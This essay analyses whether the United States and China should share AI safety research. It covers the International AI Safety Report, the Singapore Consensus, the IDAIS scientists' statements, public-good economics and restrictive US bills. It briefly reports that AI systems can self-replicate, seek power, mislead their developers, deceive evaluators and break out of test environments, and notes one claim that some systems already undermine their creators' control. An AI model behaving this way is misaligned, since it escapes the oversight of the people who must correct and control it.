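The countries at Bletchley commissioned what is now the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. China has had a nominee on the report's advisory panel. For the second edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a panel member, and more than 100 experts contributed.

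The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says that its independent experts had full discretion over the content. Sunak had taken the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, but neither the Chinese nor the US government can veto a finding in Bengio's report.

The report synthesises existing scientific evidence, so a government can take part without disclosing an unpublished test or technique. Its main use for relations with China is to give officials on both sides the same account of the evidence to start from. It can't include findings that a laboratory has kept to itself.

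### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has asked Chinese and Western experts which safety research should come next and which parts of it rivals could share. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from its Infocomm Media Development Authority describe the first Singapore Consensus, from 2025, as the shared priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. The experts sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The second edition, from July 2026, has contributors from 13 countries and adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse.

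*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information on which developers can collaborate with minimal downside. Examples include certain verification methods, risk-management standards, risk evaluations and carefully defined risk thresholds. Companies and governments may want to share these thresholds even with competitors. The paper makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

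They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety. They argue that nobody benefits from an AI accident, so sharing much of what safety researchers learn often has "little to no competitive cost".

The comparison is only partly convincing. Boeing and Airbus are commercial rivals, whereas the United States and China also have to consider the possibility of war. Some of the Consensus's priorities, such as harder tests of AI's hacking abilities, are dual use. Casper and Mindermann allow for this by recommending cooperation on "certain" evaluations, but they mostly don't specify which ones. They support the general claim by citing earlier work, including the study by Bucknall and colleagues, and Bucknall also contributed to the Consensus.

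No government signed the Consensus. The contributors took part as individuals, and their views don't necessarily reflect those of their employers. Even so, the list is unusually broad:

- Four of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Other Chinese contributors work at Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute.
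- Western contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.
- Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part.

The list does not include CAISI or the three Chinese companies whose models CAISI examined in 2026 (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai). The Consensus is good evidence that many experts in both countries agree on research priorities, but weak evidence of what the American government or those companies would agree to share.

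The 2026 edition has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which draws on what leading developers told the organisers about their own safety practices. Its ten principles include "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and ensuring that people can interrupt it. For this report, Singapore collected working practices from industry as well as summarising research, though it did so for publication rather than for a private exchange between rivals.

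### The UN dialogue of July 2026

The UN invited all 193 member states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A new 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, presented its first report there. The chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as participation "at the working level". The EU sent Roberto Viola, the European Commission's top official for digital policy. He called for independent scientific evidence that governments could trust, and warned against a "race to the bottom".

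China had a seat as a member state, but a more specific Chinese offer came from CAICT at the AI for Good summit, a separate UN event in Geneva that week. CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their AI model evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. China was outside the allies' testing network and was now inviting other countries to join its own testing and governance projects.

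Several speakers at the UN dialogue wanted to connect the existing bodies. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-chaired the safety session, suggested linking the UN panel's work to the Singapore Consensus and the network of institutes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Her Costa Rican co-chair wanted countries to agree before the next dialogue on shared terms, compatible incident reporting and ways to evaluate models in many languages. She also wanted them to work towards recognising one another's tests. Mutual recognition would bring China and America's allies much closer to joint testing than any earlier UN proposal on AI described here, but it is only one co-chair's suggestion. The dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

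### Where allied governments stand

Few official statements deal directly with sharing safety research with China, so most allies' positions have to be inferred from what they have joined and proposed.

Britain's clearest statements came from Sunak, whose government left office in July 2024. Since then Britain has become coordinator of a network that does not include China, and a member of its institute's staff has contributed to the Singapore Consensus in an individual capacity. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) urged the new foreign secretary, David Lammy, to pursue carefully limited cooperation with Beijing on AI safety. He also advised Britain to assess whether any technical exchange risked improving China's AI, and thought the government had the expertise to do so. Singer was writing from outside government, and his advice does not show what the government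 decided.

In the Seoul statement and the network's mission statement, Canada supports exchanging evaluations and information about models with "key partners", a phrase that leaves open whether China is included.

The EU wants policy to rest on independent science, as Viola said in Geneva. It also belongs to the testing network. Japan wants countries to make their rules compatible. Yoichi Iida, Japan's representative in Geneva, recommended starting from the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Japan is already comparing the Hiroshima framework with the one used in Southeast Asia, and Iida said other countries and regions could do the same. In principle that could include a comparison with China's rules, but he did not propose one.

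Singapore's officials have been the most open to Chinese participation. They describe the Consensus as the start of a wider dialogue and invite feedback and technical collaboration from all sides. Singapore also belongs to the testing network and helped lead the test of Llama.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Japan and South Korea, both American treaty allies, have tested AI models alongside China. All three took part in a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to make AI systems misbehave. Singapore organised it to see how advanced models handled Asian languages and values.

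The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the opposite exception, a general declaration that China did not sign. Allied governments have been willing to work with Chinese experts when the results were going to be public or the subject was not sensitive. They have shared unpublished results of national evaluations, and run tests that need special access to a company's models, only with one another. Together, the cases suggest that the division between summarising science and testing models is slightly misplaced.

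Companies may influence this as much as governments do. Sunak said that AI developers had trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models", and Britain's institute depends on that access to test systems before their release. An American company would probably be less willing to grant access if it thought the findings might reach a Chinese competitor. Testing whether a chatbot already on the market gives offensive answers in Malay does not raise this problem.

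## The case for sharing safety research as a global public good

Supporters of wide sharing argue that China and the United States each benefit when the other learns how to prevent AI accidents, even while they compete in other areas, because an accident in one country can harm people in another. The scientists who meet at IDAIS have made this case since October 2023, calling safety a "global public good". Chinese officials also talk about common risks and global cooperation. Both groups have mostly asked governments to coordinate and have said little about sharing techniques.

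### Oxford and Beijing

Four professors convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Their partners were the Ditchley Foundation, the research organisation FAR.AI and Russell's centre at Berkeley, CHAI. CHAI published the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) the day before the Bletchley summit opened.

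The scientists wanted governments to register the most capable models, require independent audits and be able to shut down any system that crossed a "red line". They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. They also called for a global network of safety research institutions and for "advances in safety shared widely" (IDAIS, 2023).

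That phrase is the broadest and vaguest request for sharing in the three statements from 2023 and 2024. It could mean publishing more papers or giving a rival an unpublished method. The scientists' specific request was much narrower: developers would give their risk assessments and predictions about how their systems behave to "relevant authorities". Since this came under domestic regulation, the authorities would presumably be those in the developer's own country, so an American company could comply without telling China anything.

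The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. The hosts were the Safe AI Forum, the organisation that runs the dialogues, and the Beijing Academy of AI, which Washington later put on the Entity List. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the statement, and so did the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

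- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines

The scientists asked states to agree on common standards for preventing these behaviours, and to close their markets to developers from countries whose rules fell short. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Beyond this coordination, the scientists wanted more joint research through visiting researcher programmes, conferences and workshops. Visiting researchers may learn things that are not in any paper, but their hosts decide what they see. The scientists also repeated the target of one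 third of research spending.

The Beijing signatories also wanted to stop "the most dangerous technologies" from spreading. So although these scientists favour wide cooperation, they thought governments should keep some knowledge from circulating. They did not say which safety techniques, if any, belonged in that category.

### Venice asks for joint work on verification

The Safe AI Forum held the third meeting in Venice in September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. The signatory lists that IDAIS published include former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman.

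IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from competition over AI capabilities. Under its proposals, governments would agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies, and an international body would bring their safety authorities together. Before releasing the most capable models, developers would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the model's design is safe.

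The scientists also proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for. Some of the money would go to methods for checking a developer's test results and confirming that promised safeguards are in place. States might later use the same methods to check each other's safety claims, including declarations of large training runs. These checks could involve independent audits, software that records what a developer did, or mechanisms on the chips.

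The proposed size of the funds is less certain. The IDAIS text says they should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine, reproduces the recommendations with a target of a third. The signatories may have revised the figure between versions, but it is unclear which version came first.

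The scientists who met in Venice made the most concrete request for joint technical research in the series. They wanted international teams to develop verification methods and try to break them, because a state is unlikely to trust a tool that only its rival has examined. Unlike transferring a technique, this work would not begin with one side giving the other a secret, because they would build something new together. Several Western researchers also consider this field relatively low-risk.

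### Shanghai and London

By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists were most worried about deception. They wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. The Safe AI Forum's Chinese partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hinton, Yao and Bengio signed again, and IDAIS also lists Dan Hendrycks of the American Center for AI Safety and two staff members of CAICT, the Chinese government research institute.

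The Shanghai signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring, and to agree on red lines that others could verify. An international body would coordinate standards and verification. They mainly asked researchers to develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to a finished model. Each country could pursue that work by itself.

In 2026 the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the group's meeting in London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with very little technical skill would have access to some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories expected biological misuse to follow soon after. They wanted states to commit to coordinated prevention, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen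 the safeguards on leading models and improve their ability to evaluate those models.

The London declaration gives the rival governments an easier reason to cooperate than the earlier statements did, because neither wants a criminal gang to be able to shut down its power stations. But the same threat weakens the case for sharing research indiscriminately. A detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help the gang as well as the people who repair them, so the signatories had good reason to ask for coordinated action rather than open publication of everything.

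### What economists mean by a public good

In economics a public good has two properties. One person's use of it does not reduce anyone else's (it is non-rivalrous), and nobody can be prevented from benefiting (it is non-excludable). A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrast public goods with three other kinds:

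| | Others can be excluded | Others cannot be excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Use by one leaves less for others** | Private good, such as an oil reserve | Common good, such as ocean fish stocks |
| **Use by one leaves as much for others** | Club good, such as a satellite network | Public good, such as a stable climate |

A published safety technique fits the definition well. Many laboratories can use it without using it up, and its inventor can't take it back once it is online. An unpublished technique can also be reused freely by those who have it, but the company that owns it can keep others out, which makes it a club good. Blomquist and colleagues also classify academic journals as club goods, presumably because readers have to subscribe. AI researchers mostly avoid this barrier by posting their papers and code online for free.

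Whether a technique is a public good depends partly on whether its owner shares it, so calling it a public good doesn't settle whether the owner should. An owner who opposes giving a method to China could accept everything economists say about public goods and still keep the method secret.

The Oxford paper offers a way to save the argument by separating the good itself, a world with less danger from AI, from the techniques that help produce it. If Chinese and American systems are both less likely to run out of control, everyone benefits and nobody can be excluded, but it may still be possible to withhold the techniques. The IDAIS scientists, who call AI safety a global public good, are clearly right about the lower risk, but they need a further argument to show that governments should share the techniques.

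### Why a safer rival might be worth paying for

Blomquist and colleagues describe three ways in which countries can produce a public good, and two of them supply much of the missing argument. Some goods depend on a "single best shot". If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to prove that an AI system will obey its instructions, nobody else has to. Others depend on the "weakest link". An outbreak of infectious disease in the country with the poorest surveillance, for example, can spread to all the rest.

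Protection from a runaway AI system seems to have both features. The best available technique may come from one laboratory, but the danger comes from whichever capable developer is least careful. An American company could solve the problem for its own models, and Americans would still be exposed to an accident in Shanghai. On this reasoning, the United States should want Chinese developers to have the technique for the same reason it wants other countries to have vaccines.

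This is a good argument, but it applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. It covers only failures that can cross borders, and it assumes that the Chinese developer lacks the technique and would use it. A better safety test will not help if a company skips testing because it is in a hurry. If Chinese researchers would soon find the method themselves, sharing it protects Americans only until they do.

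The paper's third way is to add up everyone's contributions. Free-riding matters most here, because a company bears the full cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit, and each country has a reason to let others pay. Free-riding is a strong argument for the spending targets that the scientists proposed at Oxford and Beijing, but a weaker one for sharing, because a government could correct the underinvestment by funding secret research.

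### Difficulties with the public-good argument

The Oxford researchers support further work on the idea but do not recommend a particular policy. They also raise several objections, including that companies may invest less in safety if they expect to give the results away. The Venice proposal partly avoids this problem because governments and philanthropists would pay for much of the research, but the funds would not cover what companies discover with their own money.

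They also worry that if safety becomes the duty of all humanity, the few companies and two governments that control most of the relevant decisions may find it easier to avoid blame when something goes wrong.

The most serious difficulty is dual use, which the paper discusses as the "safety-capability paradox". Blomquist and colleagues think a country could share tools for detecting harmful content, incident response plans, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms without advancing a rival's AI. They consider safety research much harder to separate from capability research when it involves alignment, improving reliability, or supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided.

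The paper's own sorting shows how hard this is. Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists, depending on how sophisticated the AI has to be to run them. The paper says interpretability research could enable riskier applications, but later includes interpretability tools among the work that might be "credibly separated" from capabilities. It warns that its 16 authors, who include scholars at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, don't all agree with every point. But the inconsistency probably also reflects the subject, since one interpretability tool may reveal only that a model is lying while another shows its developer how to make it more capable.

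When sharing would be useful but risky, the researchers suggest using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principle behind a method while protecting the technical details. These suggestions abandon the pure public-good model, because somebody would have to decide who receives what. They also seem more realistic than the Oxford statement's call to share advances widely.

### Beijing's official line

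Chinese officials had begun to warn about loss of control before the first IDAIS meeting. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants international limits on advanced AI. Zhang also called for systems to warn of risks and respond to them, but he did not mention exchanging research in that passage.

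Since then Beijing has made its main proposals each July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) combined the promotion of AI with "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". A year later, according to MIRI, Premier Li Qiang asked countries to "strengthen coordination" and form a global governance framework with broad consensus as soon as possible.

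At the same conference, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for countries to test AI systems for risks, share information about safety threats and set up open platforms for exchanging best practices. This is Beijing's clearest official request for sharing on AI safety. The plan also supports open-source development and help for poorer countries, so China's most generous language about sharing technology covers AI in general, as it did at Bletchley.

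The Chinese government's most detailed recent text on AI's dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee released in 2026. It lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, pointed out in a September 2026 interview with The Indian Express that the framework is only guidance. Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but current rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside the laboratory.

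The Chinese and American governments could both learn from comparing testing practices. Chinese regulators have experience assessing AI services before launch, while American companies have worked more with outside evaluators. Neither government would need to reveal how its companies train their models.

Foreign ministry statements are more general. After Trump's visit in May 2026, spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* (2026). Two months later, assistant foreign minister Liu Bin repeated Xi's call for a "just and equitable system for global AI governance", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). Guo's pairing of development with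 governance is typical of Beijing, which treats access to AI's benefits as part of the same subject, while Washington wants to discuss the dangers separately.

The ministry responded more sharply on 14 September, when Reuters asked about American calls to slow advanced AI development and a claim by Anthropic's chief executive that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman said that "threat narratives" and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Zhao took this as a reply to how Americans had framed the idea, since the ministry did not say whether it would accept a slowdown. Chinese officials are likely to distrust safety proposals that come with measures to keep China behind.

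### What Chinese experts want to share

Chinese policy scholars have made more specific and more modest proposals than their government. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to China's security ministry, wrote in September 2026 that the two countries need not share model parameters or core technologies. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. American officials are most alarmed by these kinds of transfer.

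Liu's formula excludes core technologies, so it falls short of the strongest version of the public-good argument. If a method for keeping a model under control is a core technology, the formula leaves it out, even if it might make everyone much safer. But his position is easier for Washington to accept, and Chinese companies also have secrets to protect.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, made similar proposals before the Beijing summit. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) calls for more expert dialogue, better channels for communicating about major incidents, joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Xiao's main worry is that a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected an exchange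 of testing practices, which is close to the joint discussions of testing that Xiao proposed.

Xiao adds that Chinese and American experts have kept meeting unofficially through the worst of the tensions to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and even to agree on terms. She blames Washington for treating AI mainly as a contest and says little about Chinese conduct that might worry Americans. Her colleague Sun Chenghao is similarly hopeful about the official talks. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he calls the 2024 Geneva meeting a cautious but meaningful step.

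None of these scholars speaks for the Chinese government, though all work at institutions that advise or depend on it. Their articles are reasonable evidence of what Beijing would tolerate, but they don't show that Chinese laboratories would open their own testing to Americans.

### Did the scientists influence governments?

The IDAIS statements can be criticized for not being binding. Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. He says Pugwash influenced several arms-control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which came six years after the first conference. IDAIS is only three years old, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence against it. It is fairer to judge IDAIS by whether its ideas have begun to appear in official documents.

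Ya-Qin Zhang claimed in FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for their policies. Zhang helped to found the dialogues and gave no examples, so his claim needs checking against the texts.

Of the scientists' proposals, the red lines have received the most attention from governments. The scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials in March 2024, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), another FAR.AI announcement. Two months later, ministers at the Seoul summit included deception and self-replication without human approval among the severe risks of advanced AI. Both closely resemble items on the Beijing list, but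 China did not sign the Seoul statement.

Two of the dangers in China's Framework 3.0, self-improvement and deceiving evaluators, match red lines from the Beijing meeting. The scientists' ideas could plausibly have reached the government through the CAICT staff who signed in Shanghai. But Chinese regulators could also have read the research that AI companies had published on deceptive models. Under the framework, developers are also supposed to manage these dangers, whereas the scientists wanted states to enforce a ban and verify it.

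The idea has spread more freely outside government. The World Economic Forum (2025) noted that the Beijing statement contained a concept similar to its own behavioural red lines. That September, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked governments to agree on red lines quickly (CGTN, *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, 2025). Their appeal suggests that they found existing official texts inadequate.

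Other apparent successes are weaker. The day after the Oxford scientists asked for a global network of research institutions, governments at Bletchley supported an international research network, but diplomats had almost certainly drafted most of the declaration by then. The Venice signatories proposed incident reporting two years before Washington and Beijing announced their channel, but the break-ins of July 2026 better explain the timing of that announcement. The Chinese hosts called for risk warning and emergency response in the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) chair's statement, but Zhang Jun had made a similar call before IDAIS existed.

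The requests that mattered most for research have made the least progress. No government has adopted the target of spending a third of its AI research budget on safety, and the United States and China have not agreed to jointly fund verification research. Governments often have other priorities. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group of participants to rank building poorer countries' AI capacity first before the UN dialogue of July 2026, while most other groups ranked safety first.

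In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the scientists considered voluntary commitments by companies insufficient. Hinton and Bengio had asked for an international body in Venice two years earlier, but governments had not created one.

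## The case against sharing

Opponents of sharing mostly accept that an AI accident in one country could hurt people in another. But they doubt that China would use American help as intended, or they think the help would do the United States more harm than good. Some would still talk to China about AI's dangers.

### Beijing's record

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue in *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024) that China has abused cooperation before and would do so again. Both are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. They call the public-good case for working with China "compelling" in principle and cite successful international cooperation, such as the treaty banning landmines, but they think cooperation fails when one partner acts in bad faith.

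Their main example is nuclear power. In 2006 China agreed to build its nuclear programme around the AP1000, a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. They write that over the next decade organisations tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse, and that by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They also accuse China of letting fuel reach North Korea despite UN sanctions it had voted for, building coal plants after making climate pledges, and withholding information about COVID-19 in the first weeks of its spread. Their claim that the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory with American funding remains disputed.

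The argument assumes that China would behave in AI safety as it did in these other fields, and that a partner who cheats could profit from what the United States shared. The Westinghouse case supports the second assumption for unpublished techniques, because a laboratory that explained a valuable training method would face much the same risk. However, Westinghouse had also agreed to transfer much of the reactor's technology as part of the sale, so the Chinese competitor did not depend on theft alone. The second assumption is also weaker for meetings about AI risks, which give a dishonest partner very little to steal.

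Bad faith matters less when the recipient has its own reasons to use what it receives. A Chinese company that learned how to keep its agents from breaking out of a test would probably apply the method, because it would not want them attacking its own customers. Bad faith is a bigger problem for incident notices, for which COVID-19 is a better precedent than Westinghouse. A government that hid the early signs of an epidemic might also hide an AI accident, leaving Washington to send warnings without receiving any. Even then, an American warning could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack.

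Refusing to cooperate does not prevent theft either. When Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale, the two governments had no joint safety research for those entities to exploit.

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has applied the same argument to universities. Alongside the committee's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), he released more than 700 pages of records from investigations at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic science. The records document researchers who hid Chinese appointments, payments or membership of Chinese recruitment programmes. These cases are good evidence that some researchers deceive their funders, but weaker evidence against a safety project that both governments know about, because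 the central offence was concealment.

### The value of a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and influential version of the argument from lead time in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make a decade of progress in a year or less. If that happened, a country slightly ahead at the start could soon be far ahead, including in weapons.

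Aschenbrenner also thought a lead was necessary for safety. He argued that a country two years ahead could stop at the most dangerous stage and spend several months on alignment, but that with a lead of only two months it would be afraid to stop at all. He therefore wanted American laboratories to guard their algorithmic secrets much more closely.

Supporters of this view worry about even small disclosures because AI could greatly speed up research. If it made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed, and a borrowed technique that saved a Chinese laboratory one month would equal ten months.

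Politicians have since repeated the argument, mostly without the part about safety. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reports that Moolenaar told a hearing the United States and China were in a new Cold War with AI "at the center". The Office of Senator Banks' *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the United States could extend its lead by keeping advanced chips from China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still links his argument for an American lead to safety.

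Mast was talking about chips, which plainly make AI systems more capable. His argument applies to sharing safety research only if the research would also help China catch up, which depends on how much of it is dual use. A method that made Chinese systems safer without making them more capable would not reduce the American lead.

Sharing safety research might even make the American lead more useful. If the United States paused for three months to work on alignment, a careless Chinese laboratory could use that time to build a dangerous system first. Pausing would be less risky if Chinese laboratories were safer. The lead is also only four to eight months, shorter than Aschenbrenner hoped. That would allow only a short pause, and nobody can be sure that American companies would use the lead for safety.

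Aschenbrenner opposed cooperation with China until US victory was clear. The United States should then offer a deal, he argued, sharing the peaceful benefits of advanced AI in return for agreement on safety norms and limits on the technology's spread. But if progress became as fast as he expected, the two governments might have only a few months to negotiate, with no experience of working together on AI safety.

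### What Beijing might ask for in return

De la Bruyère and Picarsic also predict that Beijing will offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for easier access to advanced American technology and data. They expect it to then sign agreements that hold back American companies, break those agreements, and demand further concessions before it complies.

This could happen if American officials wanted a safety agreement badly enough to make concessions for it and could not easily detect cheating. The second condition is realistic, because methods for verifying claims about AI training are still immature. At a 2024 meeting on AI risk in Geneva, China's delegation complained about American restrictions, which is some evidence that China connects the two subjects. Since 2026 Scott Bessent and He Lifeng have handled AI alongside trade, which would make it easy to exchange a promise about safety for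 a concession on chips.

There is no public evidence so far that China has used safety talks to win concessions. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, several months before he and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing, so the approval is a poor example of such a concession.

There is also little evidence so far that China would use an agreement to slow the United States. When prominent Americans called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry did not encourage the calls but complained about "threat narratives". One hostile statement doesn't prove that Beijing would refuse an agreement, but it suggests that the government is not eager to use safety to slow its rival.

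Washington can also hold talks without bargaining over export controls. Before the Geneva meeting, Biden's officials announced that technology controls were not up for negotiation. The concern about bargaining is therefore a reason to keep safety and export controls separate and to be cautious about agreements that nobody can verify. It is not a reason to avoid publishing safety papers, since publishing them does not depend on an exchange with China.

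### Limited returns

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel there that the results of the September 2026 summit might already be near the limit of what the current relationship allows, according to VOA. His reason was that the AI race is so close.

If McGuire is right, officials who press for joint research will spend time and political support on something that neither government will approve. They might also endanger the smaller agreements that are possible. But he doesn't oppose engagement, and said that dialogue could help both governments understand the dangers of advanced AI and build some confidence between them.

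Bessent's November offer to exchange testing practices suggests that McGuire may have set the limit slightly too low, unless the exchange never takes place.

An incident channel can also be worthwhile if its benefits are small, because it would need few resources. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that it would probably need some dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought that news of an accident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly. Preventing one misunderstanding about such an accident would justify many years of meetings. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but she thought even a modest agreement could lead to further cooperation.

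### Senator Hawley's bill

Some members of Congress have tried to restrict sharing by law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the broadest attempt when he introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. Hawley wanted to cut China off from "American ingenuity", according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

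His bill would make it illegal for Americans to do AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. It would also ban intentionally transferring "information relating to research" on AI to or from China. The bill has no exemption for safety research, published research or government officials, and it does not allow waivers. Read literally, it would bar an American scientist at an IDAIS meeting from explaining a new safety test to a colleague from Tsinghua, and it could cause legal problems for the exchange that Bessent offered.

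An organisation that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose their federal grants and contracts. The bill would also make the offence an aggravated felony under immigration law, for which the government can deport permanent residents.

Another clause would ban imports of Chinese AI technology. The ban would probably cover downloading Chinese models, including by American researchers who want to test them for dangerous abilities. By contrast, the bipartisan bill that SecurityWeek described, which would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, makes an exception for research.

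Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could stifle American innovation and weaken the technical dominance that Hawley hoped to protect. By July 2026, Hawley was still the bill's only sponsor, and it had not left the Senate Judiciary Committee (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2025).

### The SAFE Research Act

Moolenaar has targeted federal funding instead of trying to criminalise research. In August 2025 he proposed the SAFE Research Act in the House of Representatives as an amendment to the annual defence bill. He said American universities "should never be a pipeline for the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions", according to the American Institute of Physics.

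Under the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), which contains the act's text, scientists could lose access to federal grants if they or their research collaborators had links to a "hostile foreign entity" in the previous five years. The definition includes organisations on any of a dozen government lists, as well as unlisted ones that are subject to their government's influence and do certain kinds of work, such as developing dual-use technology. That could describe many Chinese AI laboratories. A university with even one research partnership with such an entity could lose all its Defense Department funding.

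Researchers could still publish under the act, but for five years after a grant ended, they would need a senior official's written permission to share unpublished results or expertise with a hostile entity. Grant applicants would have to disclose conferences with Chinese institutions and trips to China, so an American professor who attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai would have to report it. Agencies could waive the funding bans for national security reasons, but the act contains no exemption for safety research.

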